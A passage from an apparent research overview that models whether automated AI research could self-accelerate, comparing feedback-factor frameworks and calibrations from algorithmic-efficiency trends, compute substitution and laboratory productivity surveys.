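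*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also accounts for the compute that researchers use for experiments. In its model, better software increases the number of AI researchers but not the amount of experimental compute. The paper therefore multiplies λ by α, the elasticity of research effort to thinking labour, to get r = λα/β, which is κ/β with κ = λα. If thinking labour and experiments matter equally, α is 0.5 and the feedback factor is half as large, even though AI has replaced every human researcher.

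Davidson and Houlden also work out how the pace changes from one doubling to the next. Doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(κ−β), so with fixed outside inputs the next doubling takes 2^(β−κ) times as long. In Forethought's example with r at 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the one before. Forethought's ballpark figure is that efficiency might double every month or two soon after full automation, compared with about every six months before it. If the first doubling took one month, the first five would take just under ten months and multiply efficiency 32-fold. The next five would take more than three and a half years. At first, the speed-up from automation would hide this slowdown.

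Forethought and Ord use the letter r for different quantities. Ord's r is the whole exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues call this quantity the total elasticity. It equals 1 plus the net feedback, so it has a threshold at 1, as Forethought's r does, but the two values generally differ. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, Forethought's r is 2 and Ord's is 1.25. Only Forethought's r can go into the formula for the gain, and only when it is below 1.

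Burtsev reaches the threshold by a different route. He measures capability by how much the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale, and asks what happens to a small improvement that puts research slightly ahead of its expected path. The improvement makes further progress harder, at a rate σ, which shrinks the lead. It also makes AI a better research assistant, by an amount a. Only a fraction χ of that benefit survives testing, integration and the other steps on the way to a successor system. If v is the current speed of progress and delays are ignored, the lead changes at the rate

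v × (χa − σ) × lead

The lead grows if χa is greater than σ and shrinks if χa is smaller. The ratio χa/σ is the reproduction number. This is also the feedback factor, because σ corresponds to β and χa to κ. The speed v multiplies both effects, so it cancels out of the threshold. A larger budget can therefore speed up research without making the feedback run away.

If σ is 1, a is 0.8 and half of the benefit survives, the reproduction number is 0.4. Even if the laboratory removed every obstacle between an AI system's suggestions and the next model, the number would rise only to 0.8.

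Burtsev analyses the level of capability, not its growth rate, but both approaches give the same gain. A permanent one per cent increase in outside inputs eventually raises A above its old path by about λ/β per cent without the loop and about λ/(β − κ) per cent with it. The second figure divided by the first is the gain, 1/(1 − f).

### Choosing what to measure

Unlike temperature, AI capability has no accepted scale. Algorithmic efficiency is a convenient measure because it roughly determines how many AI researchers the same chips can run. Replacing A with its square root, or any other fixed power, would not change f, because β and κ would change by the same proportion and their ratio would stay the same.

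A logarithmic scale does affect whether progress looks linear or exponential. Ord's example is the Elo rating, which measures the strength of chess players. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, and those odds have grown exponentially. There may be no fact about which description is correct.

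The choice of measure can change which side of the threshold a process seems to be on. Suppose a research process has β = 1 and κ = 1.2, so that f = 1.2, and progress is measured by the logarithm of A instead of by A. When efficiency has risen to 7.4 times its starting value, the feedback factor on the new scale is only 0.8, and it passes 1 when efficiency reaches about 148 times its starting value. The research is the same, but the logarithmic scale adds a restoring effect, because steady exponential growth in A is a straight line on that scale, and growth along a straight line always slows in percentage terms.

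Ord finds that if A becomes infinite at some date, its logarithm becomes infinite at the same date. The choice of measure therefore doesn't affect whether the model has such a date, although it can affect whether progress counts as accelerating now.

Three other measures are in common use. **Effective compute** is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. According to Davidson and Houlden, the effective compute used to develop AI has grown about 10-fold a year, and they assume that half the progress comes from software. This measure has a drawback for the feedback sum because it combines an outside input, the chips, with the response the sum is supposed to explain.

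The **Epoch Capabilities Index** (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, comes closer to measuring what a model can do. Its scores are points on a scale, so a one per cent increase has no obvious meaning. Cunningham and colleagues instead use the percentage rise in research productivity for each extra point. The third measure is the **time horizon**, from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Cunningham and colleagues consider both the index and the time horizon flawed.

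Efficiency could also accelerate while capability does not. Cunningham and colleagues show that this happens if each gain in efficiency adds less capability than the last, for instance because models are approaching a ceiling. Ord gives a possible reason. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and even unlimited effective compute might not make systems trained this way good at work that nobody can score unambiguously.

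A measure can even become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures. An AI system that takes one step a minute and gets 99 per cent of its steps right fails about once every 100 minutes. At 99.9 per cent, it fails about once every 1,000 minutes. As its reliability approaches 100 per cent, the time between failures rises without limit. Progress would seem to explode on a graph of that time, but on a graph of reliability the same progress would only reach 100 per cent, which is ordinary for an easy enough task.

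Ord warns that the time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of tasks in METR's benchmark perfectly, however long they were, but it might still be less creative than a person or need far more examples to learn something new.

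## Listing the loops and combining them

So far κ has stood for AI's whole contribution to research. But a gain in algorithmic efficiency can feed back into research by several routes, and some take much longer than others.

| Loop | How a gain returns | Time to return |
|---|---|---|
| Past algorithms | Each discovery changes how hard the next one is to find | Immediate |
| AI researchers | Better algorithms give better or cheaper AI researchers, who find better algorithms | About three months |
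| AI-made data | AI produces or selects training data, which improves the next model | About three months |
| Revenue | Better AI earns or attracts more money, which buys chips and data | Months for one company, longer for the industry |
| Chip design | AI designs better chips, which run and train better AI | Many months |
| Chip production | AI and robots build more chip factories | Years |

Davidson and colleagues base the three months on the time it takes to train a leading model. Improvements made after the main training can feed back much sooner. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but manufacturers might need about a year to make as many new chips as there are old ones.

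The first loop doesn't need AI. Researchers can use old algorithms to find new ones, which works against the tendency for easy ideas to run out.

Synthetic data, meaning training examples that AI generates, is easy to count twice. If better data lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute, it already counts as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Davidson and colleagues therefore place synthetic data inside the software loop. Data that a company buys with extra revenue belongs to the revenue loop.

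Cunningham and colleagues note that the revenue loop already operates inside AI companies, which can buy more chips as they grow without raising the price much. The industry as a whole cannot do this as easily, because many of the extra chips have to come from new factories. The loop also depends on how much investors expect AI to earn, since outside investment pays for most of the companies' spending.

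The slower loops may be stronger. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, Davidson and colleagues gave the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of being strong enough to accelerate by itself, chip design about 65 per cent and chip production about 80 per cent. They rated chip production highest because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots' design makes the loop accelerate. Scarce raw materials could weaken this loop. These percentages are the judgments of three people, but if they are roughly right, a test of the software loop alone could miss a slower runaway.

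### Multiply along a loop, add across loops

Cunningham and colleagues draw the loops as a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect and an elasticity on every arrow. They multiply the elasticities along a loop to find its strength. Suppose 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.8 per cent more capable, and each per cent of capability speeds up algorithmic research by 0.5 per cent. The initial 1 per cent gain then speeds up research by 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4 per cent, so κ for the loop through AI researchers is 0.4.

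The elasticities of separate loops are added together. Suppose past algorithms also help, so that 1 per cent more efficiency speeds up research by 0.3 per cent even without AI's assistance. The total elasticity is then 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this total with 1, because the growth rate goes up only if a 1 per cent rise in A raises the yearly improvement by more than 1 per cent. In the example, the improvement rises by only 0.7 per cent, so the growth rate falls.

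In symbols, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

effect of past algorithms + κ > 1

In Jones's equation the effect of past algorithms is the exponent 1 − β. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides leaves

κ > β

which is the climate test again, with f = κ/β above 1. In the example, β is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so f is 0.4/0.7, or 0.57.

Past algorithms help research here, but they still form the restoring term because they increase the yearly improvement by a smaller percentage than they increase A, so the percentage growth rate falls. The restoring term disappears only if 1 per cent more efficiency speeds up research by at least 1 per cent without AI's help. In that case f has no meaning, because there is no restoring term to divide by.

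The effect of past algorithms should be either listed among the feedbacks or used to calculate β, but not both. Doing both would count it twice and give (0.3 + 0.4)/0.7 = 1, which would make a fairly weak loop appear to be at the threshold.

### Adding money, chips and data

With the revenue loop included, Cunningham and colleagues find that acceleration sustains itself when three contributions add up to more than 1. The first is the loop through AI researchers. The second comes from extra income that buys training compute and data, which make AI more capable directly. The third comes from extra income that buys compute for running experiments and AI researchers, which improves algorithms and so makes AI more capable. The condition is

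κ/β + y × (t + d) + y × c × (e + i)/β > 1

Here y is the elasticity of income to AI capability, where income can mean a company's revenue or an economy's output. The elasticities of capability to training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency are t, d and c. The elasticities of algorithmic research to experimental and inference compute are e and i.

The middle term is not divided by β because its path does not pass through algorithms. Chips have their own restoring term. If a company owns twice as many chips but buys the same number each year, its stock grows half as fast in percentage terms. The restoring strength for chips is therefore 1, and dividing by 1 changes nothing. The formula also assumes that purchases of compute and data rise in proportion to income.

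Suppose the three contributions are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. They add up to 0.9, so growth slows. If income responded twice as strongly to capability, y would double, and so would the second and third contributions. The total would be 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2, so growth would accelerate even though the software loop had not changed.

### When several stocks feed each other

Climate scientists can add up their feedbacks because they all respond to the same quantity, surface temperature. The formula for the revenue loop can also be a sum because all the loops in it pass through AI capability. Adding can fail when two stocks improve each other and each also has its own loop.

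Suppose that software and chips have these elasticities:

| | Software 1 per cent better | Chips 1 per cent better |
|---|---|---|
| Software research speeds up by | 0.7 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| Chip research speeds up by | 0.5 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

Without the links between them, neither software nor chips would run away, because 0.7 and 0.6 are both below 1. Under the rule of multiplying along loops and adding across them, software's own loop contributes 0.7, and the loop from software to chips and back contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The total is 0.9, which suggests that the pair does not run away either.

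That conclusion is wrong. If software and chips both improve by 1 per cent, software research speeds up by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 per cent and chip research by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per cent. Both speed-ups are larger than the 1 per cent improvements that caused them, so both growth rates rise.

The simple rule failed here because it counted the path through chips only once, whereas better chips also help produce still better chips before the benefit returns to software. The chips' own loop has a feedback factor of 0.6, and so a gain of 2.5, which raises the path's contribution from 0.2 to 0.5. Software's total is then 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, correctly above the threshold.

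With many stocks, this correction becomes unmanageable, so economists put the elasticities in a matrix like the table above. They look for a mix of improvements that produces a response in the same proportions. In this example, improving each stock by 1 per cent produces a response 1.1 times as large, and that factor of 1.1 is an eigenvalue of the matrix. The largest eigenvalue, called the dominant eigenvalue, determines whether the stocks run away together, which they do if it is above 1.

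Adding up the two stocks' own elasticities could produce the opposite error, indicating a runaway where there is none. They total 1.3, and would still do so if software and chips had no effect on each other. In that case the dominant eigenvalue would be only 0.7 and both would slow down.

The links make a large difference over time. If software and chips each start by improving about 2.7-fold a year, then after five years without the links, software would be improving 1.5-fold a year and chips 1.4-fold. With the links, both would be improving 7.4-fold a year.

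*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a network of research sectors. Progress and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress fully automated software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth in the model became infinite within six years. This result held even with bottlenecks, provided automation advanced fast enough. The simulation shows that a little automation elsewhere can add a lot to a strong software loop, though the timing depends on the assumed links between sectors.

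### Laboratories as a coupled system

AI laboratories also affect each other's research by reading each other's papers, reusing software, hiring each other's staff and sometimes using the same models. Burtsev therefore extends the reproduction number to a matrix with a row and a column for each laboratory. The diagonal entries show how strongly a laboratory's improvements feed back into its own research, and the other entries show how much it gains from each rival. Burtsev has already divided every entry by the rate at which research gets harder for the laboratory that benefits, so the threshold is again a dominant eigenvalue of 1.

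Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6, and each also gains 0.25 times the lead of each of the other two. If all three pull slightly ahead of their expected paths by the same amount, each gets back 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1 times its lead. The group runs away, although each laboratory on its own is well below the threshold of 1.

A laboratory that tested only itself could easily miss feedback that passes through its rivals. It would treat a rival's published method as an outside input and count it as part of the forcing. For the industry as a whole, the method is part of the feedback, because the rival may have found it with the help of the laboratory's earlier work.

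Burtsev compares three imaginary networks by simulating the time until the first laboratory reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the time from there to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Burtsev places AGI halfway between present capability and the limit of current research methods, and ASI 80 per cent of the way.

| Network | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
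|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 | 4.4 |

The open network takes less than half as long as the closed one to move from AGI to ASI, despite having less research effort and a longer delay. The leading closed laboratory starts exactly at the threshold, while all the open laboratories start below it, so the exchange among the open laboratories must account for the difference. The comparison with global competition is less clear, because the open network has less research effort but also a shorter delay. Burtsev chose these values for illustration, and the years are not forecasts.

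### When inputs cannot replace each other

Adding up loops lets a strong one make up for a weak one. Cunningham and colleagues give an example where this fails. Training a model requires two processes, and AI can improve only one. If each process uses half of the compute and AI makes one ten times as efficient, overall efficiency rises by a factor of only 1.8. Even unlimited improvement in that process would at most double overall efficiency.

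Economists call two inputs substitutes when more of one can replace the other well, and complements when it can do so only poorly. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. The elasticity is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Its usual symbol is σ, but it is unrelated to Burtsev's σ.

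*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the usual model of AI research makes it too easy to replace skilled workers with a larger number of less skilled ones. If only the total amount of labour matters, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

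Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that are complements. AI can then improve in **capability**, the share of tasks it can do at all, or in **efficiency**, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Writing better code with the same compute counts as a gain in efficiency, because AI could already write code.

The table shows how much research a laboratory could do in this model if σ is 0.5, compared with its human researchers working alone. The columns give the amount of work its chips can supply, as a multiple of what the human researchers can supply.

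| Share of tasks AI can do | AI supplies 9 times | AI supplies 18 times | AI supplies 99 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 18 | 55 |
| 99 per cent | 10 | 19 | 100 |

In the first row, extra AI labour adds almost nothing, because people still have to do half of the tasks and the rest of the work cannot proceed until they finish. Even unlimited AI labour could not raise the total above 4. In the first column, raising AI's share from 90 to 99 per cent adds nothing, because the same chips have to cover more tasks and the laboratory already uses all the labour it has.

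A software intelligence explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a return for each:

efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

In these formulas, A is the general level of AI technology. When A rises by 1 per cent, the work that AI does per unit of compute rises by η per cent, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent. Each return is the number of times its limit on research doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

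In the long run, the feedback factor f is the smaller of the two returns. If the efficiency return is 0.8 and the capability return is 3, f is 0.8, and raising the capability return to 10 would not change it. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency return is close to the threshold and the capability return is well above it, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

In this model, AI never quite takes over every task. If it did, human labour would no longer be a limit, and the outcome would depend only on the efficiency return. While some tasks remain, the capability condition is whether AI is taking them over fast enough. An explosion can therefore begin before full automation.

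A sum of elasticities is still correct for a small change today, even when inputs are complements. But the same sum may not hold once one input has become abundant and another scarce.

### The dispute over experimental compute

Tadepalli's model includes the inference compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out experimental compute. When the number of chips is fixed, the outcome could depend on whether AI researchers can replace experiments with more thinking.

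Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each answer would imply once AI can do everything human researchers do. The table gives their conditions in terms of κ and β.

| Researchers and experimental compute | Long-run κ | Condition for a runaway |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, σ above 1 | λ | λ greater than β |
| Borderline, σ equal to 1 | λ × weight of labour | λ × weight of labour greater than β |
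| Complements, σ below 1 | 0 | β below 0 |

If researchers and experiments are complements, extra AI researchers eventually add nothing, because they are waiting for experiments. A runaway would then require each discovery to make the next one proportionally easier. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have produced a runaway without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

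More researchers could plausibly make up for limited compute by choosing their experiments more carefully, or by trying ideas on small models before using much compute. But someone eventually has to test ideas at a large scale. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's case that researchers and compute are complements, which notes that complementary inputs are common in other parts of the economy. Epoch AI acknowledges that it knows of no good estimate for AI research. Even on its view, software progress could accelerate for a while before the shortage of compute stopped it.

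Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They tested whether laboratories used more compute per employee when compute became cheaper relative to wages. The effect was strong, with an estimated σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labor substitutes.

Useful experiments may have to grow as the leading models do, so Whitfill and Wu then measured experimental compute by the number of nearly full-sized experiments it could run. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

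The same spending records support both results. Laboratories devoted a growing share of their budgets to compute. The price of a unit of compute fell relative to wages, so the shift looks like a switch to the cheaper input. But the cost of a nearly full-sized experiment rose faster than wages, so laboratories may instead have spent more on experiments because they could not do without them.

The data cannot show which of these readings is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies, and the employee counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed much over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second.

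The borderline case also matters because it can bring the feedback below the threshold without an absolute shortage. In a later online discussion, Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If these spending shares reflect each input's contribution, labour has a weight of about 0.41, and κ is less than half what it would be with substitutes. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give compute a weight of about two thirds, which cuts the returns by roughly two thirds, to below 1.

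Much depends on how well researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the compute predicts the result at full size, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu assume that this ability stays constant. If AI researchers became steadily better at it, they could run a growing number of useful experiments on the same chips, and the limit set by those chips would keep rising.

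Training could run into a similar limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that algorithmic gains have been larger for models trained with more compute. If new algorithms need ever larger training runs to be useful, progress would stall when the number of chips stopped growing. However, researchers may have found such algorithms only because compute was growing and they were looking for ways to use it. With a fixed number of chips, they might look for different ones.

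Experiments inside the laboratories could settle more of this than data on past spending can. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling either input alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the inputs are complements.

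### Choosing the calculation

The loops can be added if they all feed back through one quantity and the inputs can replace each other. If several stocks, sectors or laboratories improve each other, the combined feedback is the dominant eigenvalue. If research needs every input and none can replace another, the combined feedback is the smallest return.

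## Estimating each term from data

For most of these loops, nobody has published enough figures to estimate their strength. The loop through AI researchers is the best documented, so Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only that one. They leave out the revenue loop, partly because they expect it to be slower.

### A product of three terms

In their calibration, the feedback factor is a product of three terms:

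f = return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability

The return to research is λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. The other two terms describe how a gain in efficiency leads to more research effort.

Growth in Jones's model settles at λn/β, so the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate by Anson Ho and others that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance falls to a third each year. For effort, they combine the growth of staff at leading laboratories, two to three times a year, with the growth of the world's AI chips, about 3.3 times a year, and estimate that effort also triples each year. The growth rates are the logarithms of these yearly multiples, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3,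 or 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across past models, doubling the training compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. In the units of their formula, this gives an elasticity of about 6.5, so 1 per cent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

The middle term is the hardest to estimate because there is almost no direct evidence of how much an extra ECI point adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues instead calculate how much it would have to add for f to reach 1. With the other terms at 1 and 6.5, each point would have to make research 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at this threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per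 cent more productive.

For comparison, they estimate what a point has been worth recently. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its programming agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The whole calculation is then

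f = 1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 = 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

Dividing the rounded 9 per cent by the rounded 15 per cent gives 0.6 instead. The two values correspond to gains of 2.3 and 2.5, so the loop would eventually more than double the growth rate of efficiency without running away. Anthropic's staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive over the same 16 points to reach the runaway threshold.

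The calculation mixes data from two models. The staff were describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are Opus 4.8's lead. If Mythos Preview scored two points higher than Opus 4.8, for example, f would be 0.50.

### How much AI speeds up research

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Respondents compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and Cunningham and colleagues think four is very likely an overestimate.

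Self-reports of this kind have known problems. METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic risk report criticised the staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

People may also report how much faster AI makes them when researchers want to know how much more value they create. Suppose a scientist has AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer to build by hand. The time saved overstates the benefit if the dashboard was never worth building by hand. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI. Cunningham and colleagues give the result as 1.4 to 2 times. Using those figures instead of 4 lowers f to between 0.14 and 0.28. However, the respondents included academics, founders and managers as well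 as engineers, and may have gained less from AI than researchers at a leading laboratory.

Randomised trials avoid relying on self-reported gains, but they have become hard to run. In METR's early-2025 trial, which Tadepalli also draws on, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. AI made them slower on average. In a later trial, developers did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) reports that some were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. Some also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they did other work while waiting for an AI agent. METR considers the trial's central estimate a poor guide to the real effect.

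Even a correct figure for staff productivity would overstate the middle term, because research also needs experiments. If labour has a weight of 0.41 in research effort, as OpenAI's reported spending suggests, a fourfold gain in labour increases research effort only 1.8-fold, and f is 0.23.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle term from spending. If a laboratory divides its budget well, the share it spends on an input equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. The middle term is then the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by the percentage by which one ECI point increases their effective number. Estimates from 2023 imply an increase of roughly 15 to 30 per cent per point.

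No laboratory has published the spending share, but we can calculate how large it would have to be for f to reach 1. If a point is worth 30 per cent, AI researchers would have to account for just over half of all research spending. If a point is worth 15 per cent, f would fall just short of 1 even if they accounted for all of it. These limits are no more reliable than the 2023 estimates, which combine two studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

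The figure of 0.56 may also be too low for the present, because it rests on an average over 16 points and Cunningham and colleagues think each point is probably becoming more valuable. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

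A rise like this could change the answer. Suppose AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last 4. The total gain would still be fourfold and the average still 9 per cent per point, but f would have been 0.38 over the first 12 points and 1.13 over the last 4, so the loop would already be above the threshold.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers can estimate algorithmic progress from published models, without relying on self-reported productivity, but the estimates differ widely. The table shows the figures Cunningham and colleagues collect and the f each would give with the other values held fixed.

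| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | f |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining at small scale | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the scale of leading models | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 1.18 |

The feedback becomes a runaway above about sevenfold growth a year. Ho's 2026 estimate is tenfold, so using it changes the result from bounded to runaway even if our assumptions about AI's help with research stay the same.

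The tenfold estimate may not be safe to combine with the other values, though. The calibration assumes that a model's score depends on efficiency multiplied by training compute, and training compute has grown fourfold to fivefold a year. If efficiency also grew tenfold a year, scores should rise by about 25 points a year, but Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16. Threefold growth in efficiency would imply about 17 points a year, which is closer to the observed gain.

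If tenfold growth is correct, a doubling of efficiency probably adds fewer points than the calibration assumes. With an elasticity of 4.2 instead of 6.5, tenfold growth would correspond to a gain of 16 points a year, and f would be about 0.76. This check is crude because the figure for compute growth is an industry trend since 2010, and Anthropic's own training runs may have grown at a different rate.

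The growth of research effort matters just as much. If effort doubled each year, the return to research would be 1.6 and f would be 0.89, but if it grew fivefold, f would be 0.38. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold growth, though they acknowledge that the surge in OpenAI's internal use of coding models implies a much faster rate. They keep the older figure partly because their estimate of efficiency growth is from 2024.

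Newer figures would not necessarily improve the estimate, because the ratio of the two growth rates equals the return to research only while growth is steady. If AI has recently sped up progress, dividing the faster growth in efficiency by the growth in staff and chips alone will make the return look higher, because the result includes AI's help. The middle term will then count that help a second time.

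### Tadepalli's two returns

Tadepalli's calibration has two parts, because the model requires AI to become both more efficient at the tasks it can do and capable of more tasks. The efficiency return is again the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, but efficiency here means the work AI does per unit of inference compute. Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four estimates.

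| Basis of the estimate | Yearly growth | Weight | Return if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling cost of running open models | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Pretraining of 231 language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The first estimate is based on changes in the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. It has the most weight because it is the only one that concerns running models rather than training them, but the data cover only a few models over a short period.

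The last estimate is low because it comes from a study in which most of the algorithmic gains depended on how much compute the model used. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. If we left this estimate out and kept the relative weights of the others, the efficiency return would be 1.26.

With all four, efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold annually. The number of staff at leading laboratories grows at 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold. The efficiency return is the ratio of these rates, 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

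Estimating the capability return requires a measure of how quickly AI takes over tasks that only people could do. Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli uses the length of tasks AI can complete. METR's time horizon for leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software and the rest to growth in training compute, which would stop in a software intelligence explosion.

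The next step is to find out how much work each doubling of the horizon covers. Tadepalli takes 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing, weights them by length, and fits a curve to the long ones. On this curve, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that had still needed people. The curve's exponent is 1.31. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, the return is

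1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

when Tadepalli uses the unrounded inputs.

This looks well above 1, but two of the inputs are weak. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took longer than four hours, and those 15 determine the exponent. Starting the fit at one hour instead gives an exponent of 0.52 and a capability return of about 1.4. The elasticity of substitution has never been estimated for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows a value from a model of the whole economy. If tasks could not replace each other at all, the return would be about 1.3. With both changes, it would be about 0.5.

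Tadepalli varies all the inputs in a simulation and gets 95 per cent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return. The smaller return determines f in the long run, so the central estimate is 1.07.

That figure is nearly twice the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues, even though the returns to research are similar, at 1 in their calibration and 1.07 in Tadepalli's. The estimates differ because Cunningham and colleagues also multiply the return by AI's current contribution. At present, 1 per cent more efficiency adds only about 0.56 per cent to research effort. In Tadepalli's model, this figure approaches 1 as AI takes over almost all of the work. The 0.56 estimate therefore describes research today, while Tadepalli's describes research that AI mostly does by itself. Together, they suggest that the feedback is now well below the threshold and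 could rise to somewhere near it. Experimental compute, which Tadepalli's model leaves out, could keep it lower.

### Earlier estimates

Economists were estimating the return to software research before AI contributed much to it. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it from the history of computer chess. Later estimates covered computer vision and language models. Tadepalli collects these estimates, which all give the value f would have if AI did all the research and experimental compute were not a limit.

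| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The only central value below 1 comes from chess, the field least like current AI research. The language-model estimate is the most relevant, and its whole range is above 1, but Ho and Whitfill themselves argue that it falls below 1 once experimental compute is included. Tadepalli's 1.07 is within the older range, so newer data has not settled whether the return is above or below 1.

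### What the laboratories' figures measure

Laboratories publish many figures about how AI helps their research, but few match a term in the calculation. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's new code in May. Using 8 instead of 4 would give an f of 0.84, but Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code and not their quality.

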